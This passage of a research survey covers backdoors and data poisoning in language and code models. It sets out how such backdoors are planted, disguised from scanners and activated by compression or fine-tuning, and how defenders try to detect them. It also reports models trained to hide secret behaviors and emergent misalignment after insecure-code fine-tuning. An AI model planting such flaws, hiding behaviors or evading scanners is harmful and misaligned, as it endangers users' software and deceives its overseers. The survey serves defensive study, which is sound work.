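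8-bit compression did more damage than 4-bit, even though it stores weights more precisely. This is probably because compression programs scale each group of weights by the largest one in it. If the largest is 0.5, an 8-bit program can store values about 0.004 apart. If an edit has put a weight of 50 in the same group, the spacing grows to about 0.4 and every weight smaller than 0.2 becomes zero. The common 4-bit method uses much smaller groups, so one huge weight distorts fewer other weights.

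Pruning, another kind of compression, deletes parts of a model that do little. A user who pruned neurons that stay inactive on ordinary text might unknowingly delete a Lazarus backdoor, though Zeng and colleagues caution that this depends on the pruning rule.

### Backdoors that the published checkpoint does not have

Lazarus rewrites dormant neurons, but its backdoor works as soon as the attacker publishes the model, so a tester who guessed the trigger would see the payload. Some attackers publish a model that behaves normally even when the trigger is present. The malicious behavior appears only after the user compresses or fine-tunes the model.

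The version that relies on compression exploits rounding. If a program rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical when compressed. An attacker makes a malicious model, then retrains it to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The published model passes its tests, but the malicious behavior returns when a user compresses it. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this on language models in 2024.

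The attacker can test in advance exactly how compression will change the weights, because the popular compression programs are public and many always round the same weights in the same way. Programs that adjust the rounding to a sample of the user's own text are harder to predict.

Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behavior. Li, Wang and colleagues note in *Dormant Backdoor* that most earlier work treated clean fine-tuning as a defense. They make it a step in the attack. An attacker can do this by simulating the victim's training. If θ is the published model, a clean step with learning rate η produces θ − ηg₂, and the attacker looks for a θ that behaves well before such steps but misbehaves after them. In 2025, Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, used simulated fine-tuning to make models that inserted advertisements or refused ordinary requests after users fine-tuned them.

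An attack that relies on the user's fine-tuning should be less reliable than the rounding attack, because the attacker cannot know a stranger's data, learning rate or number of steps. But both attacks defeat the usual process, in which someone vets a model once and many people then adapt it. A hub that tested the published checkpoint thoroughly, even with the right trigger, would find nothing. The user would have to repeat the tests on the exact file they intend to run, and few people who download a model to save money will do that.

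### Who downloads the tampered copy

All of these attacks fail if nobody picks the attacker's copy. The most popular open-weight models come from well-known companies, and a stranger's upload has to compete with them. One way to do that is to impersonate a known developer. In a 2023 demonstration that Zeng and colleagues recount, the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the real developer's name with one letter missing. The edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

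A careful user can avoid a misspelled name, but a publisher's reputation covers only the files it releases itself. Someone who trusts Alibaba may still download a stranger's 4-bit copy of a Qwen model because the official one doesn't fit on their computer. Zeng and colleagues warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. A user who can get the original can find any direct edit by comparing the two sets of weights, as TechRadar notes. This is harder with a fine-tuned or compressed copy, because nearly every weight has changed for innocent reasons, though an edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons far more than the rest. A digital signature would not show that a model was safe when it was signed.

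The case with the widest reach is an insider at a trusted publisher who alters the weights before release. Users would then get the backdoor from the official source, with no clean original to compare it against. The attacker still can't control what users do with the model. Some will fine-tune the backdoor away, some will compress the model until it breaks, and some will run it in an agent that has no internet access or uses a command format that doesn't match the payload.

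## Models that write insecure or malicious code

A model that writes code can do harm through the programs people build with it, which may run for years on computers the model has no access to. By contrast, an agent with a planted command does harm only on machines where it can run that command.

### Why attackers might choose code

Developers train code models on public repositories, online folders that anyone can create to share code. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) noted in *You Autocomplete Me* that developers often chose repositories by their number of stars, GitHub's version of a "like". About 600 stars put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular, and several websites offered stars for sale. Poisoned files don't have to work as programs, because nobody runs the files in a training set. The researchers only made sure that the grammar of theirs was correct.

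A planted flaw can also pass for an honest mistake. One of the planted flaws was ECB, an encryption setting that cuts a message into blocks and encrypts each one separately. Identical blocks still look identical after encryption, so an eavesdropper can see where the message repeats. Programmers already choose ECB by mistake, so someone who finds it in a colleague's code has little reason to suspect an attack.

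A model that suggests ECB to everyone spreads the weakness widely, but the attacker still has to find programs that contain it, and any tester can see the bad suggestion. If the model suggests it only in one company's project, the attacker knows where to look and testers elsewhere find nothing. An attacker might instead teach the model to recommend a malicious package, a bundle of ready-made code that a program downloads and runs. The code the model writes then has no flaw itself and includes only the package's name, and the attacker can change the package's contents later.

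Registering a package name that models already invent is an easier way to get them to recommend a malicious package than poisoning them. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) found more than 205,000 names of nonexistent packages in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Newer models probably invent fewer names, and poisoning would still let the attacker choose which programming tasks lead to the package.

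### From autocomplete to disguised flaws

Schuster and colleagues attacked code autocompleters, which suggest the rest of a line as a programmer types. To target one repository, they looked near the top of its files for text that is rare elsewhere, such as a copyright notice or the name of an in-house module. One to three such features usually covered most of the files. They then wrote examples in which ECB, an insecure encryption mode, followed the feature, and others without the feature that used a secure mode, so that only the feature predicted the flaw. Further examples kept the model's related suggestions accurate.

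They fine-tuned an autocompleter based on GPT-2, a small early language model, on these files. The chance that its top suggestion was ECB rose from 0% to 73% in the targeted repository and stayed near zero in others. An untargeted version of the attack raised it from 0% to 100% everywhere. These figures are for an attacker who controls the model directly. The researchers also tested one who can only add files to public repositories.

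The flaw was visible in the poisoned files, so a developer could have scanned the training data for it. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2024), Hojjat Aghakhani and colleagues avoided such scans by putting the poison in comments, the notes that programmers write for one another and that scanners usually skip, and by leaving out the most suspicious word of the flawed code. Each poisoned file had a random word in its place and the same random word near the trigger, so the model learned to copy whatever word stood near the trigger into the flawed code. When a programmer's own file later had the real word near the trigger, the model wrote the complete flaw, which no training file had contained in full.

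The disguise made the flaw harder to learn. With 160 poisoned files among 80,000, about 4% of the model's suggestions after one pass through the data contained a flaw that exposes websites to malicious scripts. After three passes, about 21% did. Without the disguise, the share was about 30% after a single pass. A developer could defeat the attack by deleting comments before training. The poisoned model's suggestions also contain the flaw openly, so a scanner on the programmer's computer might still catch it.

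CodeBreaker, an attack that Schneier on Security's *Subverting LLM Coders* brought to a wider audience, addresses that last weakness. It uses a language model to rewrite flawed code so that the code does the same thing but scanners no longer recognize the flaw, either in the training data or in the suggestions. For instance, a scanner that searches for a dangerous function by name won't find it if the program assembles the name while running. Such code can look odd to a person, so hiding a flaw better from scanners may make it easier for a careful colleague to notice.

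In all of these attacks, the trigger must appear in the victim's work. *Poison with Style*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls it unrealistic to expect outsiders to insert trigger words into programmers' prompts, or programmers to type them on their own. Its attack uses code formatting as the trigger instead, because editor plugins apply popular formatting styles automatically. The attacker fine-tunes a model to follow the style of the prompt, then to write vulnerable code when that style matches the trigger, and publishes the model. A poisoned 32-billion-parameter model wrote vulnerable code in up to 95% of triggered tests. The attack is poorly suited to targeting one company because it reaches everyone who uses the trigger style.

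### Cheap demonstrations in 2026

By 2025, a hobbyist could plant a simple code backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model trained for half an hour, on fewer than 100 examples, to add a malicious script to any web page it writes.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model with only ten examples. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reported that it took about an hour and cost less than $100. Antipov (2026), in a fuller Russian account titled *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, explains that she first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then planted a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, and the flaw kept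 appearing with new prompts and unfamiliar subjects.

Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to change, which agrees with most of Bowen and colleagues' measurements. Sun and colleagues also used ten poisoned examples, in their case to influence poems. But Antipov doesn't name the model or give the share of answers with the flaw, so her result is hard to compare with the others. A flaw that appears on every subject is also easier to find than one confined to a single project.

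In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada planted the more selective kind of backdoor. He works for AISLE, which sells security products, including a service for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Mada trained adapters for five models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. He intended the models to fix bugs normally and to add one extra line, which prints a harmless message, only when the bug was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

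Of his 2,500 training examples, 802 contained the extra line. Another 787 showed the same bugs and fixes in other projects in the same programming language, including other operating systems' kernels. These served the same purpose as Schuster's safe examples, teaching the models that the trigger was Linux and not kernels in general. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics chip and cost about $30.

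All five models added the line in all 613 Linux tests and in none of the 328 others, and they always fixed the bug correctly. With only 328 tests outside Linux, the true rate of adding the line there could still be close to 1%. The tests of whether the models recognized unfamiliar Linux code were narrow, because all 463 prompts involved just four files. The two patches that Mada prints are also short, generic functions labeled with the names of real kernel files. The models may have learned to rely on the file's location more than on the code, and the experiment can't separate the two.

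Poisoned data made up 32% of the training data, so the experiment shows what a supplier of models or adapters can do, but it is weak evidence of what a stranger could do by posting code on the web. Mada cites the 250-document study and adds that code models need even less poison, because a 2025 experiment used about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. Anthropic was more cautious about extending the 250-document result to code.

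The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so users who insist on the official release never receive it. This is a good answer to both demonstrations, but it doesn't address tampering before the official release.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes code well. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike, like AISLE, sells security products.

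The researchers gave R1 50 coding tasks, combined each with 121 variations of a description of whom it was working for, and asked for five answers to each combination. The share of answers that were vulnerable rose from 19% with no description to 27.2% when R1 was told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

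Each variation produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly three comparisons out of 100, and CrowdStrike had about 120 comparisons to choose from. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. Prompts about Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, also led to significantly worse code, which supports the finding. Another language model scored the answers, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

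In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. The site had user accounts and an administrator's page but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* calls the political context a "smoking gun" and reports that the flaws disappeared when the prompt was neutral. But CrowdStrike itself reports that a similar website for football fans also had flaws, though much less severe ones.

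CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, although the behavior resembles a backdoor in that certain words irrelevant to the task make the code less secure. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things and, by accident, to write worse code for them. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan, which suggests that its training covered Falun Gong.

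Fine-tuning can cause side effects of this sort. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it then suggested enslaving humanity when asked for its thoughts on people and AI (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike's explanation would require the reverse effect, with political training leading to insecure code, and nobody has shown that this happened in R1.

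The small size of the effect suggests that it was accidental. The rate in Mada's models rose from 0% to 100% when the trigger appeared, while R1's rose by less than half. CrowdStrike saw the same pattern, often more strongly, in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This also suggests an accident, because distillation is more likely to pass on a general attitude than a backdoor with a rare trigger. But an attacker who wanted deniability could plant a small effect on purpose.

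A better test would be to give R1 tasks unrelated to security, such as algebra problems or recipes, with the same political descriptions. If those answers got worse too, the decline would more likely be a general side effect. A decline confined to security would look more suspicious. The training data could settle the matter, but DeepSeek hasn't published it. Semgrep remarks in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem", so even with the data, people might disagree about what to call the result.

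### Whether review would catch the flaws

Companies can check the code a model writes by having employees read it, running scanners that look for known weaknesses, and testing whether the program works.

Common scanners flag ECB, but ordinary tests would miss it because a program that uses ECB still encrypts and decrypts correctly. A scanner would probably miss the unprotected administrator's page in R1's website, since it can't easily determine which pages should be private. A test that tried to open the page without logging in would have exposed the mistake. A malicious package may pass both kinds of check unless the company allows only packages it has approved.

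Mada argues that a reviewer who sees a correct fix will approve the patch. He didn't test this on reviewers, and his extra line would be easy to spot because it has nothing to do with the bug. A serious attacker would work the flaw into the fix itself, and nobody in these experiments measured how often programmers notice such flaws.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so human reviewers have far more to read than they would write themselves. If a backdoored model plants ten flaws in a company's software and reviewers catch each one 90% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. The flaws they catch may not lead anyone to the backdoor. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no trigger, so a reviewer who finds a flaw will probably fix it without investigating further.

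A tester who already suspected that the word "Tibet" mattered would still need about 400 answers with it and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. Mada's backdoor, by contrast, would show up in a single test if the tester thought to try the Linux kernel. A company can improve its odds of finding a flaw by testing a model on the company's own code, where a targeted attacker would want the flaw to appear.

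Laboratories can also use models to review code. A reviewer built from the same tampered model might miss the same flaws, so one from a different developer is safer. Even that reviewer could fail, since GPT-5 mini missed every malicious tool action in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. A miss could be unusually serious at an AI laboratory, where the flawed code might filter the next model's training data or control who can change its weights.

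All of this depends on somebody checking the code before it runs. But coding agents often run commands as they work, and the hijacked agents that Minnich and colleagues describe could give an attacker access before a reviewer sees anything.

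## Whether defenders can find poison or a backdoor

Code review catches planted flaws one at a time, so a developer would rather remove the poison before training or find the backdoor before release. That means searching a huge corpus for a few bad documents, or searching a model's possible inputs for the few that trigger the backdoor.

### Base rates in the training data

Suppose an attacker slips 250 poisoned documents into a corpus of a billion, and the developer's filter catches 90% of poison and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean documents. The filter flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so roughly one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. One person spending a minute on each would need about eight working years to read them all. The filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in 4.4 million if half of the flagged documents were to be poisoned.

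A developer who just wants to remove the poison can delete everything the filter flags, because a million documents are only 0.1% of the corpus and Ai2's ordinary filters discard far more. But the developer then never learns whether there was an attack or what the trigger was. Some filters also delete much more clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a poison filter for captioned images, removed 5% to 10% of the data in unpoisoned single-source collections and 20% in a mixed one.

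The poison that a filter misses is the bigger problem. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but if an attacker posted 10,000, a filter would have to catch 99% of them to leave only 100. A filter that passes one poisoned document will probably also pass others written the same way, so an attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it.

The filters developers run on web data mostly check a document's form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a public code filter on the output of a service that feeds deliberately faulty code to AI crawlers. Two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. For text from programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages, adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised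 the share that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Filters designed to find unusual examples can fail too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. The poison read like normal questions and answers on the subject. Most of the filter settings found none of it, and the best one missed more than half.

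### Poison with little to filter

Even a perfect search for the trigger and payload would miss an attack whose training data contains neither. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, built one as a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that a company had trained on it. They chose a secret prompt and response made of random tokens, and used a trained model to compute gₛ, the gradient that would teach it the response. They then searched for other text whose gradient, gₚ, pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximizing

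cos(gₚ, gₛ) = (gₚ · gₛ) / (‖gₚ‖‖gₛ‖).

Training on this text changes the weights in much the same way as training on the secret would. The researchers pretrained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. When they gave the largest model the secret prompts, it ranked the correct response tokens among its most likely predictions so often that a clean model would have less than a one in 10⁵⁵ chance of doing the same.

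The method hides the secret, but the poison is a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier marked every poisoned document as low quality. The attacker must also know how the target model divides text into tokens and must first train a similar model. The attack would be much more worrying if someone could make the poison read like ordinary prose.

Poison can be hard to find when it works through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. In the 2025 experiment with owls, the poisoned data was sequences of numbers, so a filter looking for mentions of owls would have found nothing. Later researchers traced the effect to a small share of the tokens, the ones where a model with a different preference would have written something else. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly prevents the trait from passing on. But finding them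 requires comparison models with other preferences, which a developer who got the data from a stranger wouldn't have.

Researchers still disagree about how general subliminal learning is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common kind of adapter.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a sentiment poison that works even between unrelated models, and tested 11 defenses that act on the data. Two of the defenses, a count of unusual words and a review by a language model, caught every example of a conventional backdoor that relied on an odd inserted word. Neither caught more than 6% of the sentiment poison, even with full information about the attack. They flagged about the same share of clean data, so they were hardly better than chance.

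After the informed language model filtered the pro-British dataset, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favorite on 56% of 50 questions. When a random tenth of the data was deleted, the figure was 50%. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the figure only to 44%, though paraphrasing weakened some other attacks much more.

These tests favored the attacker in two ways. All the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so removing a few percent of them could make little difference. The researchers had also screened the poison with the same language model that later served as the filter. A real attacker could do this too if the developer used a public model as its filter.

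Developers can also trace a behavior back to the data responsible. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of doing this. The simplest uses the same cosine as *Winter Soldier*, but computes gₛ from examples of the unwanted behavior and gₚ from each training example. Training examples with high scores probably caused the behavior.

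The best of the three methods used a more elaborate score. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the 30% of examples it scored highest were enough to produce the full preference for dogs. It did much worse at finding the data behind a preference for elephants, and none of the methods could reliably find the responsible examples for the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. The developer must also know what behavior to look for to use any of them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same weakness in existing methods for preventing subliminal learning.

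### Asking the finished model

Ordinary evaluations give a model a set of prompts and score the answers. They can reveal a slant that affects everyone, but they will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

An auditor can search more actively by questioning the model. In one test, Draganov and colleagues asked the model directly about its preferences and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed abnormal. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of a model poisoned to favor Ronald Reagan in general, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method did substantially worse when the planted sentiment depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated auditor that questions a model over several turns, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

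Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviors. They had an AI agent investigate each model with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the model being investigated. Behavior planted through documents was easier to uncover than behavior planted through demonstrations. If this holds for pretraining, the factual documents that made Hu and colleagues' backdoor so persistent might also make it easier to find.

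### Reconstructing the trigger

Early methods for finding triggers targeted image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to any image. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the change is probably a planted trigger. A language model has no short list of labels to try, and its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so even a three-token trigger could be any of more than 30 trillion combinations.

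*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger to text the model itself generates. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often output their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests fragments of them as possible triggers.

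The scanner scores each fragment on three signs that it is a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of an ordinary prompt draw very little on a trigger placed before them. Second, a trigger tends to make the output more predictable. Third, it makes the model's usual answer less likely. The scanner then tries the ten highest-scoring fragments on ordinary prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

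Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that anyone can try.

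The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger did so about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to ignore fragments. The researchers also focused on fixed triggers planted by supervised fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about poison from pretraining. Microsoft adds that the scanner requires the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

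A model may not memorize the poison, either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorization.

### Looking at activations

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a reference model believed to be clean. They fine-tune the reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for those on which the models' activations differ most.

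One backdoor in the study responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while near misses scored 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required the user both to mention working for the federal government and to ask for a policy opinion, with triggering prompts at 7.0 and near misses at 3.7.

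With this method, a tester doesn't need to guess the trigger but does need some prompts that come close to it. The researchers added a few groups of such prompts to their test set by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible when the trigger is a popular subject like Harry Potter, but less so when it is a random string.

In 2024, Anthropic tried a simpler method, a linear probe, on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. It took two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's activations for "no" from those for "yes" gives a direction, d. The probe scores a new prompt x as d · h(x), where h(x) is the model's activations at the end of the prompt. A prompt that triggered the backdoor scored higher than a safe one more than 99% of the time.

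The probe can flag a triggering prompt before the model writes anything, but it can't find the trigger before someone uses it. If one prompt in a million sets off the backdoor and a probe flags 1% of safe prompts, it raises 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A developer could still send the flagged conversations to a slower, more careful check.

The result may also depend partly on how Anthropic made the backdoors. Triggered and safe prompts differed so clearly in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic warned that this could be a side effect of the training method.

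*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to understand, with only a few active at once. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some features detected triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing such a feature did not always stop the payload. The researchers already knew the triggers. An auditor who didn't would have to work out which of many unfamiliar features matter.

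### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these methods look for traces that a backdoor happens to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could avoid leaving any. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key k. With it, the firm can turn any application x into a nearly identical x′ that gets the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

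|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, where h̃ is the backdoored classifier and h an honestly trained one. In other words, no practical test can tell them apart much better than a coin toss.

They proved two versions. In the first, the tester can only submit inputs and see the decisions. If secure digital signatures exist, the firm can backdoor any classifier so that the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The backdoored classifier reverses its decision when certain digits of the input form a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce.

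In the second version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The proof for this version covers only two simple designs: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The firm follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the "random" numbers itself. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

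Neither result settles whether defenders can find a backdoor in a language model. The first doesn't apply to a developer or user who has the weights and might find the part of the model that checks signatures. The second depends on knowing the distribution that honestly trained weights come from, which nobody can describe for a large model with many trained layers. Researchers have since extended the guarantee to language models with a technique for scrambling programs, but Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues call that technique impractical in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026).

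Choudhary and colleagues hid backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers by adding random noise to some of the weights. They proved that finding the backdoor is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in random data. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that has similar noise, not with the original, so a user who has the original could still see that someone had changed the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee that would hold even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

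In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the training or the weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only supply poisoned data is in a weaker position. Suppose V(x) is 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the model to learn this rule from m labeled examples. A defender with m examples of their own can run the same training procedure and learn V about as accurately. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model to learn from the poisoned data.

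Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, and both failed when the rule was cryptographically hard. But the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered prompts, which real defenders usually lack. It also does not cover poison optimized around a secret, such as the text in *Winter Soldier*.

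### What moving second is worth

Anthropic stresses that defenders have the advantage of moving second, and this holds against a stranger who posts poison on the web. The stranger can't adapt this year's poison to a scanner that a developer builds in two years, and the developer can search its stored data again whenever detection methods improve.

The two searches can also help each other. A developer who recovers a rare string from a backdoored model can search the corpus for it. Almost no clean document would contain the string, so this search avoids nearly all of the million false alarms, and the matching pages might lead to the attacker. This wouldn't work for subliminal poison or for the text in *Winter Soldier*, because neither contains what the developer would be looking for.

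Defenders who don't know the trigger lose much of this advantage. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can be the act of fine-tuning the model, or several short strings scattered through a conversation, whereas Microsoft's scanner looks for one continuous string. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was a company's name in a file path, which might not stand out from the ordinary text a model recites.

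A supplier can also adapt a backdoored model to published defences before releasing it. For example, it can build Microsoft's scanner from the published description and retrain the model until it passes. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew their method and found that the attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, but they tried only one kind of evasion. A developer could keep some of its tests secret from suppliers, though not from an insider who can look them up.

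## What real attackers have done so far

Researchers have tested scanners almost entirely on backdoors they planted themselves, because hardly anyone has caught a real one. Skeptics about data poisoning emphasize this shortage. The table lists the main cases in which outsiders tampered with a model or its data, or seemed to try. It excludes cases involving a developer's own staff, such as the ByteDance intern.

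| Case | What changed | Effect on a model's behavior | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Messages the bot learned from | It posted abuse | Offensive posts, until Microsoft withdrew it | Strong for the posts, weaker for the cause |
| Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites | Web pages that crawlers and chatbots read | Some false answers through live search, none shown through training | Misinformed users | Strong that pages reached a training archive, weak beyond that |
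| Chinese state media | Text in training data | Probably more favorable answers about China | Slanted answers | Fairly strong, but probably not a deliberate attack |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face, 2026 | Scripts and model files | None shown | Risk of stolen passwords and hijacked computers | Strong, but this is ordinary malware |
| Protest by artists and programmers | Images and code posted for crawlers | None shown in a commercial model | None shown | Strong that people posted the poison |
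| Sabotage by data labelers | Labels | Worse models | Unknown | One anonymous survey answer |

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the closest case to what researchers warn about. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted over 3.6 million articles published in a year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites had almost no human visitors. According to a summary by Ridl, a website on Russian affairs, the group concluded that the sites' main purpose was to feed propaganda into AI systems. That is a reasonable guess, though people paid to produce propaganda may also publish articles nobody reads to justify their budgets.

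In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of answers. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data, but many chatbots also search the web while answering. Feeding a chatbot false claims through search is an inference-time attack, which a developer can stop by blocking the site.

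The dates make training an unlikely explanation for those early results. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found only 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The chatbots that NewsGuard tested had probably finished pretraining before the growth began, though developers' own crawlers may have visited the sites earlier.

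*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, also points to live search. In April 2025, the researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin claims and collected 416 answers. About 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% (34 answers) linked to a Pravda site, all in response to prompts about obscure claims. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets publish so little that a search finds mostly propaganda. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as false.

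They argue that deliberate manipulation would have shown up across all kinds of prompts. This is doubtful, because poisoned training data would probably also have the most effect where there is little reliable text to counteract it. An operator who publishes many articles on an obscure subject could exploit that lack of reliable text through both training and search.

Later results depend heavily on the questions asked. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, tested five models and found much less propaganda than the earlier small studies had, especially in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, and about 70% of the answers repeated contested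 or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. GDI attributes this to live search. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian propaganda outfit and found that about one in six supported or amplified those claims.

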